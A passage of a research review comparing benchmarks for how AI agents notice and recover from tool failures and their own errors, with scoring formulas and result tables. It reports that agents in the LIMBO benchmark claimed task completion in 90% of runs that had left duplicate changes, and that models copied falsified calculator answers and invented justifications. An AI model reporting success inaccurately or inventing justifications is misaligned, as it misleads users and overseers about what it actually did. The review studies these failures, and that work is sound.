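| ToolLLaMA2-7B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The last three models, which had extra training on tool use or agent tasks, did worst. Huang and colleagues suggest that narrow training damaged their general abilities, and say that two of the three can barely follow the instructions. These models' scores are therefore poor evidence about whether they notice errors.

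The overall score is a weighted sum:

overall = 0.2 × reflect + 0.3 × correct + 0.05 × retry + 0.45 × skip or finish

Averaging the parts of each score and applying these weights gives the published totals to within about 1.3 points.

The weights matter a great deal for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It comes seventh overall, with 55.83 against 60.93 for GPT-3.5, a much older model. On model errors alone it comes second:

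Claude 3.5 Sonnet: (0.2 × 68.65 + 0.3 × 81.26) / 0.5 = 76.2

GPT-3.5: (0.2 × 67.04 + 0.3 × 64.73) / 0.5 = 65.7

In the total score, Claude gains 5.3 points over GPT-3.5 by handling model errors better, and another 1.4 from its retries. It loses 11.7 points on "skip or finish", mainly because it often kept repeating a failed call. Tool failures count for half of the total score but make up only 424 of the 2,740 cases.

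Huang and colleagues weighted each ability by how much it matters for completing a task. This is reasonable, but a company whose tools rarely fail would want different weights. The ranking also depends on the prompt. In a separate version of the benchmark, models wrote out their reasoning before each action. On that version's base cases, Claude avoided repeating the failed call 94.4% of the time, up from 57.2%, and scored 71.8 overall against 64.8 for GPT-3.5.

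### Which errors models notice

The scores differ far more between kinds of error than between the better models. Each cell below gives the percentage of implanted errors that the model noticed, followed by its correction score.

| Implanted error | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 23.4 / 59.2 | 10.2 / 56.3 | 36.9 / 55.9 |
| Invented tool | 97.7 / 70.4 | 93.3 / 65.7 | 94.0 / 59.3 |
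| Wrong argument name | 79.7 / 92.8 | 93.2 / 90.6 | 95.4 / 91.1 |
| Wrong argument value | 86.2 / 90.2 | 94.1 / 90.8 | 97.0 / 93.7 |

A call to the wrong tool with valid arguments usually runs without an error message, while the other three kinds of error often trigger one. None of the 14 models noticed more than 37% of the wrong-tool errors. Models noticed most invented tools but corrected fewer of them, presumably because a message that a tool doesn't exist may not name the right one.

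The correction scores for wrong tools overstate how well models recover, because a model can make the right call without noticing the error. Suppose a user wants a meeting room and the implanted call books a hotel. The user still needs the room, so the obvious next step is to call the meeting-room tool. A model that did this would get full marks for correction even if it left the hotel booking in place.

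GPT-4o noticed 72% of the implanted errors when all four kinds are weighted equally. But 61% of its own errors on the existing benchmarks were wrong tool choices, the kind it was worst at noticing. Weighting the four rates by how often GPT-4o made each kind of error on those benchmarks lowers the figure to 49%.

### Other people's errors and the model's own

Tsui found that models correct fewer mistakes in their own text than in a user's. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in tool use in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* Their benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, has 968 annotated dialogues in ten domains, with 88 tool functions. They injected both user and assistant errors, and gave 12 models two tasks. In the critique task, the model diagnoses errors in a dialogue between other parties. In the self-reflection task, it detects and repairs tool-use mistakes that appear as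 its own.

Liu and colleagues found that models could reliably identify errors by the user but struggled with errors by the assistant, and that performance dropped sharply from the critique task to the self-reflection task. A blind spot for their own mistakes could explain both results, but so could other differences between the conditions. Self-reflection includes repairing the error, which is harder than diagnosing it, and user errors differ in content from assistant errors. A stronger test would give the model the same dialogue and the same question each time and change only who supposedly made the call, as Tsui did with text.

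Outside feedback appears to help with tool errors. In *ToolCritic* (2025), human reviewers inspected revised replies by Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The percentages correspond to 37 replies after self-reflection and 45 in each of two feedback conditions.

| Outcome of the revision | Self-reflection | Full feedback | Error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or better | 9 of 37 | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
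| No useful difference | 15 of 37 | 13 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Missed an error | 10 of 37 | 5 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
| Caught the error but failed to fix it | 1 of 37 | 0 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Made the reply incorrect | 2 of 37 | 3 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

The numbers are small, but full feedback more than doubled the share of useful revisions. Feedback on the error alone did no better than self-reflection. In text tasks, models were found to usually fix a mistake once they knew where it was, but fixing a tool call may also require knowing what the tool expects. In every condition, revision made few correct replies incorrect, and it more often achieved nothing.

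### Errors among parallel calls

CriticTool places its error in the most recent call, so the model doesn't have to search earlier calls for it. Agents that make several calls at once have a harder problem, because a failure in one branch can affect later steps in another. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests this with 10,626 cases.

Each case contains a plan in the form of a graph, with arrows that connect every step to the steps that need its result. If Dep(*v*) is the set of steps that *v* depends on, and *s*(*u*) is 1 when step *u* is complete, then *v* can run only when

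*s*(*u*) = 1 for every *u* in Dep(*v*)

In each round, the model reads the previous plan and the latest tool results, then writes a diagnosis and an updated plan. It has to work out which call failed, why, and which later steps the failure affects.

Guan and colleagues use 14 kinds of error. Four concern the structure of the plan, such as a wrong dependency between steps. Four concern arguments, and six concern tools, including missing and redundant calls. Some cases are real runs that went wrong, and others are correct runs with injected errors. The easier level has an error in the latest round. At the harder level, an early error has spread through later rounds, or the run contains several errors.

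Their example is a request for a layout of a vegetable garden. One step returned an empty result because an argument had the wrong type. The agent blamed an earlier step and added a new one to redo the whole job, which led to further errors. It finished in 18 rounds when 6 would have been enough. One item in the scoring measures this waste:

efficiency = *S* × min(1, *G*/*T*)

Here *S* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, *G* is the fewest rounds the task can take, and *T* is the number the agent took. The garden run scores 6/18, or 0.33. A test that only checked whether the agent finished would score it 1.

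Every model, including GPT-4o mini from 2024, completed between 89% and 95% of the tasks. But on a 100-point scale for the quality of the plan, the diagnosis and the repair, every model averaged below 70. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, did best, with 69.2 at the easier level and 66.9 at the harder one, while GPT-4o scored 51.5 and 44.7. GPT-5.2 had the best diagnosis score at the easier level, 81.8, but scored only 41.2 for its repairs, so a good diagnosis did not guarantee an efficient repair.

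These scores are not recovery rates, though. A language model judged 13 of the 15 items, and its scores matched human scores exactly in 81% of the sampled judgments. It was told to mark strictly and, on some diagnosis items, to give full marks only to answers that cite specific steps, tools or error details, so a model that fixes the problem with little explanation loses points. The test also lacks a set of error-free controls like CriticTool's, although one scoring item penalises unnecessary changes to the plan.

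Guan and colleagues compared kinds of error for two models and found that redundant calls were the hardest for both to diagnose. At the easier level, GPT-4o mini scored 31.9 on redundant calls and 57.4 on wrong arguments, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 69.3 and 84.3. Because a redundant call usually causes no explicit failure, this finding agrees with CriticTool's result for wrong tools and extends it to a model from 2026.

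### Is an implanted error the model's own?

Implanting gives every model the same error at the same point in the same task. When models run freely, a strong model errs mainly on the hard steps, so comparing its recovery rate with a weak model's is unfair. Implanting also covers errors that a given model rarely makes, and the correct answer is known.

The main objection to these tests is that the tested model might never have made the error itself. If it would always write `body`, it already knows how to call `Email.send` and only has to notice that someone changed the name. A model that writes `content` on its own may have misunderstood the tool, and may still misunderstand it when it tries again. Tsui's small models rarely corrected their own errors, even when those errors appeared in a user's message.

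How the evaluator writes the error also matters. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes breaking a correct call in one of four fixed ways, by swapping it with the next call, repeating it, replacing its tool, or corrupting its arguments at random. This takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, but models don't choose arguments at random. The procedure also forces an error message every time, so it leaves out silent failures, which are the hardest for models. CriticTool's filtered errors are more realistic. Guan and colleagues found all 14 of their error types in real runs, so such errors do occur, though the tested models might not all make them.

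CriticTool's own figures allow a rough comparison of implanted and natural errors, because its cases come from BFCL v3 and T-Eval and Huang and colleagues also measured natural recovery on both. GPT-4o made 70 wrong-tool errors and 6 wrong-value errors on BFCL v3. If it corrected these as well as it corrected implanted errors of the same kinds, its recovery rate would be

(70 × 59.18 + 6 × 90.22) / 76 = 61.6%

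The actual rate was 28.6%. The table repeats the calculation for the three models that took part in both experiments.

| Model and benchmark | Expected from implanted errors | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BFCL v3 | 61.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, T-Eval | 72.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BFCL v3 | 61.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, T-Eval | 74.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, BFCL v3 | 37.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, T-Eval | 48.0% | 51.1% |

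In five of the six comparisons, models recovered from natural errors much less often than their results on implanted errors would predict. Part of the gap comes from other differences between the tests. CriticTool's prompt includes an instruction to watch for errors, and the prompt in the natural runs doesn't. The correction score also gives partial credit, and the natural runs may include tool failures. The comparison therefore can't measure how much harder a model's own errors are to recover from, but it suggests that scores on implanted errors overestimate how well models handle their own.

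To test the objection directly, researchers could save the errors a model makes naturally, replay them under CriticTool's prompt, and compare how well the model corrects them with how well it corrects implanted errors of the same kind at the same steps. If it corrected both equally well, the objection would be much weaker.

Even that test would still use a recording, which can't respond to an unexpected call. Suppose an airline agent's recorded conversation contains an inserted error that changes a reservation to the wrong date, 21 December. The tested model may suspect a mistake and sensibly look up the reservation before changing anything. Under CriticTool's rules, it would get no credit for correction, because the reference answer is an immediate call with the right date, and the recording has no reservation for it to read.

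## Tests that make tools fail while the agent is working

In a live run, unlike a recorded conversation, the tools (or simulations of them) respond to whatever the agent does. The evaluator makes a chosen tool fail partway through, and the agent has to work out how to finish the task. It might retry, fail again, look for another tool, and adapt its remaining steps to the different data that tool returns.

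Live runs are harder to score fairly because there may be several acceptable ways around a failure, and an agent that makes an early mistake may never reach the tool that the evaluator broke.

### How ToolMaze builds its tasks

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, deals with the first difficulty by listing every valid route in advance. It has 270 simulated tools modelled on real services. Of these, 78 retrieve information, 69 transform it, and 123 take actions such as booking a flight. The tools look up their answers in fixed tables, so every model works with the same data. Some also track earlier calls, so a calendar tool stops offering a time slot once the agent has booked it.

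To make a task, a language model first combines tools into a graph whose arrows show which calls need the results of others. Zhu and colleagues then enumerate the valid routes through the graph by swapping in tools, or series of tools, that do the same job. Next, a language model writes a user's request to fit the graph. Another model sees only the request and works out which tools it requires, and the task stays in the benchmark only if that answer matches the graph.

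The tasks come in four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks at each level.

| Level | Ways round a failed tool | Average calls per route | Average valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None: the task is a single chain of calls | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One step has a substitute | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | One series of tools can replace another series | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such choices within one task | 11.0 | 6 |

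Each of the 400 tasks has five versions, one without failures and one for each combination of explicit or silent and transient or permanent failure, for a total of 2,000 instances. Transient failures affect only the first call, while permanent ones affect every later call to the same tool. Explicit failures return a message such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" when transient or "Tool Permanently Removed" when permanent. Silent failures, which Zhu and colleagues call implicit, include a temperature of −50 °C for a city, a count of ten items beside an empty list, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

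A language model wrote the false data for ToolMaze's silent failures and was told to make the errors obvious to any reader, even one who didn't check another source. These failures should therefore be easier to notice than a plausible but wrong date in a reservation record.

Every model receives the same false response. Zhu and colleagues also prevent agents from avoiding a failure by luck. When several tools can do the same job, the harness breaks whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working. In C4 tasks, it does this separately for each group of interchangeable tools.

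### Task success, recovery rate and recovery cost

ToolMaze has three main measures. The first two are simple shares:

task success rate = successful runs / all runs

recovery rate = runs that met the failure and recovered / runs that met the failure

Correctly giving up counts as both recovery and success. Giving up is correct when a C1 task has a permanent failure, because the agent then has no way to complete the task.

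The two rates can differ because an agent may recover from the broken tool but then fail the task by making a mistake in a later step.

The third measure penalises wasted calls. Let *c* be the number of calls the agent makes from the failure to the end of the task, and *c*\* the smallest number that would have been enough. For a run that met the failure,

cost = 1 − *S* × *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*)

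where *S* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. An agent that needed 4 calls and used 10 has a cost of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A failed run always costs 1.

The published recovery cost is the average of these costs over all runs, with runs that never met the failure counted as zero. If 50 of 100 runs meet the failure and each has a cost of 0.6, the average is 0.3. A model can therefore appear efficient because it often fails before it reaches the broken tool.

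This quirk affects the ranking. Under silent permanent failures, Qwen3.5-397B completed 2.25% of tasks at an average cost of 0.69, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 6% at a cost of 0.92. Since every failed run that encounters the failure has a cost of 1, Qwen can have encountered it in at most about 71% of its runs. ToolMaze's overall score averages task success, recovery rate and one minus the cost. With the standard prompt, Claude scored lower (27.4) than all three Qwen models (29.7 to 31.6), although it completed about a third of the tasks overall and they completed about 22%. Claude's recovery rate was somewhat lower than theirs, but most of the difference in overall score comes from its higher cost, so the separate measures are more informative than the ranking.

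### What happened with and without a warning

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the request and never mentions that tools can fail or that the agent may stop. The warning prompt says that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that other combinations of tools may work. It tells the agent to check whether results make sense, and to stop and report if no tool can do a required step.

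The table gives task success rates for eight of the models. In the failure columns, the first number is for the standard prompt and the second for the warning prompt.

| Model | No failure | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0 / 75.5 | 27.0 / 39.5 | 5.75 / 27.75 | 6.0 / 25.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60.0 / 66.25 | 32.5 / 37.0 | 8.0 / 14.75 | 8.5 / 17.0 |
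| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.25% | 59.75 / 65.25 | 30.0 / 42.5 | 6.75 / 43.25 | 9.0 / 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75% | 68.0 / 71.25 | 34.75 / 46.75 | 12.0 / 25.5 | 9.75 / 19.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5 / 44.25 | 22.75 / 25.25 | 9.5 / 9.25 | 7.25 / 9.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.25% | 42.5 / 48.5 | 15.5 / 27.75 | 4.75 / 11.25 | 4.75 / 8.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.25 / 48.75 | 18.75 / 24.0 | 3.25 / 9.5 | 2.25 / 6.0 |
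| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5% | 40.5 / 46.5 | 16.5 / 18.25 | 6.25 / 7.5 | 4.5 / 5.0 |

The ninth model, GPT-5.5, completed 70% of the tasks when no tools failed. Across the four kinds of failure, it completed an average of 31.2% with the standard prompt and 43.6% with the warning. Small differences in these results mean little, because Zhu and colleagues list two success rates for each model when no tools fail, apparently from repeated runs, and the two differ by up to 3.5 points.

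A model that does well with working tools may still recover poorly when they fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on working tools, at 77%, but fell to 5.75% under silent transient failures, where it only had to notice an absurd result and call the tool again. The warning raised this to 27.75%. It also brought Claude's success after explicit transient failures to within 1.5 points of its score on working tools, so Claude could already retry but often didn't without the warning.

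Even warned agents handled silent failures much worse than explicit ones. With the warning prompt, the average recovery rate for transient failures was 81.4% when they were explicit, 53.75 points higher than when they were silent. For permanent failures, the explicit rate was 38.1%, 20.5 points higher than the silent rate. Zhu and colleagues report the average of these two gaps, 37 points. The gap was smaller for permanent failures because agents often failed to recover even when they received an error message that the tool was gone, not because they handled silent failures better.

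Part of the poor performance on permanent failures comes from the standard prompt. In C1 tasks with such a failure, the right response is to stop, but the prompt tells the agent to complete everything. Gemini succeeded in 9% of the C1 tasks with explicit permanent failures under this prompt and in 60% with the warning. Claude rose only from 6% to 21%, so the prompt isn't the only cause. Zhu and colleagues show one run in which a model recognised that a time-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data but called the next tool anyway.

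### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues claim that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than success on clean tasks does. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open models against the logarithm of total parameter count. In these fits, a tenfold increase in size goes with 17.85 more points of success on clean tasks and 4.88 more points of recovery, a ratio of 3.66.

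Six models is a small sample, and their four developers trained them on different data with different methods. Only Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B are from the same generation. The second is 11 times larger, but with the standard prompt the two have nearly the same clean success rates (41.5% and 42.0%) and average recovery rates (29.5% and 29.6%). In the results listed with the warning prompt, the larger model leads by 6.5 points on clean tasks and 3.2 points on recovery, so its lead on clean tasks is about twice its lead on recovery. Neither comparison supports a precise ratio, and much of the trend across the six models may reflect who trained them.

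The two measures also differ in how much they can rise. With the standard prompt, each of the six models recovered from fewer than 13% of silent failures, which lowers its average recovery rate regardless of its size. The results do support the weaker claim that good performance with working tools does not ensure good recovery.

### Four other benchmarks with injected failures

Several other groups built tests in 2026 that make working tools fail. The closest to ToolMaze is ToolBench-X, which Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) used to test twelve models in *Beyond Function Calling*. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) limits the number of steps, calls and retries an agent may use. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) traces each failed call back to the first stage that went wrong. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines tool failures with changes to the task and repeated attempts.

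| Benchmark | Failures injected | Grading | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench-X (Tian and colleagues) | Changed tool formats, arguments lost on the way to the tool, timeouts and crashes, changed output formats, conflicting sources | Final state of the simulated system or the right answer in the reply | No model solved more than 51.3% of 1,106 solvable tasks |
| ToolMisuseBench (Sigdel and Baral) | Changed tool formats, rate limits, timeouts, refused permission, misleading error messages | Final state, plus minimum numbers of calls and successful calls | All three agents solved 25% of 1,000 test tasks |
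| ToolRobustBench (Zheng and colleagues) | Altered tool descriptions, unclear requests, misleading results, execution errors | Exact match with the right call and result | Altered results did the most damage to the seven models |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Configurable tool failures in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping | Final state | Success on a single attempt overestimates reliability by 20–40% |

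The agents in ToolMisuseBench follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well language models recover. They still show that measuring only recovery can mislead developers, because recovery can improve greatly while task success hardly changes. On the timeout tasks, an agent that repaired its arguments recovered in 50.2% of tasks and the simplest agent recovered in none, yet their success rates were 50.2% and 49.9%.

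ToolRobustBench tests language models, but only on one call at a time. After an execution error, the model has to say whether the call succeeded, whether a retry makes sense, what kind of failure occurred and what result to keep. This tests diagnosis well, but the agent doesn't have to carry out a recovery over several steps. *ReliabilityBench* runs whole tasks, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a later study of agent reliability, notes that *ReliabilityBench* covers only two models and short tasks.

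Every hazard in ToolBench-X leaves at least one way to the right answer. ToolBench-X checks this by running both the clean route and the intended recovery route before accepting a task. It therefore can't show whether an agent knows when to stop. *Bench2Robust* (2026) tests this by adding three kinds of episode to existing benchmarks, where the agent must retry, switch to an equivalent tool, or recognise that no route remains. It compares 7 models on 10 quite different sets of tasks. With these failures added, performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points.

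### Whether agents lack a diagnosis or more attempts

ToolBench-X includes an experiment on why agents fail. Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 tasks and gave each model a second chance whenever it failed. In one condition they briefly told it what was wrong with the tool environment, and in another they gave it ten more rounds but no information. They also ran the same tasks with working tools to see how well each model could do.

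The injected failures lowered the models' scores by roughly 35 to 50 points. The hint restored 25.5 to 35.5 of those points, while the extra rounds restored only 3.5 to 11.5. For example, GPT-5.4 mini reached 84.0% with the hint and 52.0% with extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%.

The difference between hints and extra rounds is good evidence that agents can often recover once they know what the problem is, which matches what Tyen and colleagues found for mistakes in text. But the gains are larger than a deployed agent could expect, because both conditions began only after an evaluator with the right answer had established that the agent was wrong. The agent therefore had no chance to spoil a correct result, as in the early self-correction studies that used an answer key.

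The agents' first reactions also suggest poor diagnosis. After the first failed call, models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs and stopped in fewer than 12%. Neither frequent retrying nor frequent switching between tools was associated with high accuracy. In 48.6% of failed runs, the model made many more calls without solving the problem, and another 26.7% ended early or with an invalid answer. Across the twelve models, the number of calls relative to the number of tools in the task correlated only weakly with accuracy (*r* = 0.33). Simply allowing more retries in the harness would therefore fix few of these failures.

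### When a change succeeds but the reply gets lost

Extra retries can also do harm, because a request that timed out may already have taken effect.

Li (2026) points out in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that ToolMaze, *ReliabilityBench* and similar tests do not track whether a failed write (a call that changes something) took effect. Li's benchmark, LIMBO, records every change in a ledger. Its six simulated services handle billing, email, tickets, social media posts, data and software deployment. A run counts as a task success if the required changes are in place at the end and nothing else is damaged. For exactly-once success, the agent must also never have made a required change more often than requested, so a double charge counts against it even if the agent later refunds it.

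Many services prevent duplicate requests with an idempotency key, a code that the client sends with a request. The service carries out the request only once for each key and answers any repeat with the original result. In LIMBO's ordinary version, some writes accept these keys and others don't. The table lists five of the failures that Li injects.

| What the agent sees | What has happened | Safe response |
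|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The request never ran | Check, then send it again |
| Timeout | The request ran, and the reply got lost | Check, then leave it alone |
| Timeout | The request is still on its way and will run 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Send it again with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout on a batch | The service processed the first half | Check, then send only the missing rows |
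| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and both copies ran | Prevent it by sending a key with the first request |

When a write succeeded but the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the write in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Every task included a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When this sentence was removed, the weaker and faster models made markedly more duplicates, while the strongest were unaffected.

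The same strong models left a duplicate write in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice. Careful checking can't solve either problem. In the first case, the agent checks the record too early, finds no change, and reasonably sends the request again. In the second, it has made one correct call and received a success message, so it sees no reason to act further.

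The agents rarely knew what had happened. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Why checking first is sometimes not enough

Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can guarantee a single execution when requests may arrive late. Compare two situations that both begin with a timeout. In one, the request has vanished. In the other, it will run after a delay δ. Let λ be the time that a completed change takes to show up in the records, and suppose the agent's strategy always completes the task within a time *T* when the request has vanished. To do that, it has to send the request again within *T*. If

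δ > *T* + λ

then everything the agent can observe up to that moment is the same in both situations. It must therefore send the request again in both, and in the second situation the change happens twice.

For example, take an agent that finishes within 60 seconds whenever the original request has vanished, using a service whose records update at once. If the original request runs after 90 seconds, the customer pays twice. The agent could instead wait, but only a known limit on delays would tell it how long. In one of Li's conditions the delays range from 40 seconds to 2 hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half exceed about 9 minutes. After an hour, the share of requests still on their way is

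ln(2 h / 1 h) / ln(2 h / 40 s) = 0.69 / 5.19 = 13%

The proof does not cover an agent that is allowed to leave the task unfinished. An airline agent can tell the customer that it is uncertain whether the change went through and transfer her to a person. That avoids the second charge, though it leaves her waiting.

Idempotency keys let an agent retry a request without risking a duplicate. The agent repeats the request with the same key until it gets an answer, and the service carries it out only once. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For all the remaining duplicates, the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

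Li graded 25,930 runs with nine models. For failures that a check can resolve, differences between models accounted for 53% of the variation that the study could explain. For failures that a check can't resolve, the services' rules, such as whether they accept keys, accounted for 81%. The choice of harness mattered little, except that exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% when software around the model retried failed requests without reporting the retries to the model. Developers who add automatic retries to make an agent more reliable can therefore make it less safe.

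### Software that checks before it retries

A harness can check whether a tool call worked, rather than leaving this to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts a wrapper between the model and its tools. The wrapper sends each call with an idempotency key. If the response leaves the outcome unclear, the wrapper waits and then checks the outside system for the intended change. It reports success if the change is there, resends the call with the same key if the change is definitely missing, and keeps checking within a fixed limit if the result is still unclear.

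The check has to cover everything the call should have done. One test task is to record an invoice, and a failed call may create the row but leave out the amount. A check that only looks for the row would miss this error. Developers have to write a complete check for each kind of call, since the wrapper can't infer it from the tool's description.

Mansoor and colleagues found far fewer duplicate actions with the wrapper and about the same rate of task success. Their main comparison has 300 runs on two tasks with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. They told the agent without the wrapper to retry failed calls without checking and not to use keys. The result therefore shows that a careful procedure beats a careless one, but not how much the wrapper would help a strong model that already checks.

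Mansoor and colleagues derive their keys partly from the time of the request, rounded to an interval. If the software recalculates the key for a retry in the next interval, the key changes, and the service may carry out the request twice. A key based only on the task and the arguments avoids this problem, but if the user wants to make two identical payments, the service will treat them as one.

### Separating the ability to do a task from the ability to recover

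An agent that fails a task with a broken tool might have failed it anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, therefore run every test in pairs, once with working tools and once with a failure, under the same settings. They then calculate

conditional recovery = pairs in which both runs succeeded / pairs in which the clean run succeeded

Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the newest models in these tests, completed 389 of 480 clean runs with a simple retry policy. It completed 82 of the 389 matching runs in which the reply to a successful write was lost, a conditional recovery rate of 21.1%. GLM-5.2's rate was 21.9%. Duplicate changes occurred in 65.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs and 51.3% of GLM-5.2's.

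These figures don't contradict Li's 0.5%, because they measure something else. In UndoBench, the simple retry policy automatically resends a failed call up to three times after any error. The duplicates largely reflect this policy and are weak evidence of what Gemini would do if it decided for itself whether to retry. In the same benchmark, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters recovered at least as often as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, which also suggests that the model's ability was not the deciding factor.

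UndoBench better shows how the timing of a failure affects recovery. With the same retry policy, Gemini and GLM together recovered in 78.4% of pairs when the call failed before it changed anything, and in 21.5% when it failed after the change. Retrying is a good response if nothing has changed but dangerous after a change, and the agent may see a similar error in both cases. A single recovery score that combines the two cases depends heavily on how many of each the evaluator included.

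Keys helped only where the service supported them. When agents attached keys to every write but only some services recognised them, conditional recovery rose from 21.5% to 33.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Sah and colleagues made all the services recognise keys, conditional recovery reached 97.2%, with no duplicates. These results come from only 12 workflows, each repeated many times. Repetition makes each workflow's result more precise, but it can't show how well the results carry over to other kinds of work.

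There is little evidence on other very recent models. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol completed every recoverable case observed in one experiment that included lost replies, but the study's harness blocked duplicate writes.

### Half-finished changes and undoing

Some changes take several steps, and a failure can interrupt them partway through. Sah and colleagues tested this with four workflows and the same two newer models. Simple retries recovered in none of the 310 pairs where the clean run succeeded. Keys did no better, because a key protects a single call and can't complete or reverse a series of steps.

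A policy that checked the outside system before each retry recovered in 25.9% of the pairs, but all of these came from one workflow. There, the agent had to launch a new version of a cloud service and then direct traffic to it. The check found the new version already running, so the harness skipped the launch, and the agent went on to the traffic. In the other three workflows, checking wasn't enough:

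- An interrupted Git operation (Git keeps track of versions of files) left behind a lock that blocked further changes.
- The storage service did not show a partly finished upload, so the harness uploaded the data again.
- A database had created some of its tables, but its own list of completed changes did not include them.

Noticing an error helps little if no available tool can fix it. In the Git case, the agent would have needed a way to remove the lock safely.

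Undoing a wrong change is harder still, and these benchmarks hardly test it. UndoBench has no results for policies that reverse earlier steps, because Sah and colleagues gave the agents no prepared reverse actions. They also leave failures during an undo to future work. One LIMBO task requires the agent to refund a duplicate charge and keep the original, and penalises it for refunding the wrong one, but the mistake already exists and the user asks for the repair. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent that cancels the wrong reservation notices the mistake by itself, checks whether the seat is still available, and asks the customer before rebooking.

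## Failures that produce no error message

To recover from a silent failure, an agent has to question a normal-looking result without an error message to prompt it. Agents tested in ToolMaze recovered far less often from silent failures than from explicit ones, but success rates can't show whether the agents missed the problem or noticed it and couldn't work around it.

An agent can have several reasons to doubt a result:

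- The result conflicts with what the model knows. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, give the example of 120 × 131. The answer has to end in zero, so a calculator that returns 15,721 must be wrong.
- The result conflicts with another result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, mentions a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, and a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it.
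- A second check contradicts the result, as when an agent reads a reservation back and finds that a confirmed flight change never took effect.

### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues gave 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt included a calculator's answer, which the researchers had falsified by changing a digit, adding a digit or changing the sign. A true answer of 25, for example, might become 21, 205 or −25. The models could ignore the calculator and solve the problem themselves.

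When the calculator returned a wrong number, the models tended to copy it and invent a justification. As a result, their accuracy fell far below what they achieved without a calculator, by up to 47%. A short disclaimer that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

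Sun and colleagues then mixed in 300 correct answers and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. Without a disclaimer or written reasoning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of them correctly, although it had solved only 23% of the sums with a broken calculator under those conditions. So it could often recognise a bad result that it would otherwise have used. But guessing would score 50% on this test, and asking a model whether to accept an answer encourages it to doubt that answer. With a disclaimer or similar warning, the smaller models tended to reject correct answers too.

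The number of changed characters predicted whether models would reject a wrong answer better than the size of the error did. For example, changing 123 to −123 makes an error of 246 but adds only one character. Models caught fewer errors when the answer was a very large number, and they caught errors more easily in sums they could solve themselves. The larger models also caught most errors in sums they couldn't solve, so a model can sometimes detect an error without knowing the correct answer.

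Sun and colleagues also tested errors that arose naturally in the tools of a simulated household robot. The robot's object detector might label a tomato as an apple, or its planner might send it into an obstacle. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the tools' outputs from an image and a description of the task. Their best F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, were between 60 and 69.

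### Noticing a wrong value in the middle of a task

A calculator's answer is unusually easy to check, because the model can redo the sum. Kraishan tested a more typical setting, with 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in areas such as travel booking, share trading and file management. The tasks had a median of five user messages. Six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, made 1,920 runs.

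Most runs had a single injected failure: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a silent corruption. A corruption changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field. The underlying data stayed correct and later calls worked normally, so an agent that checked again could find the true value.

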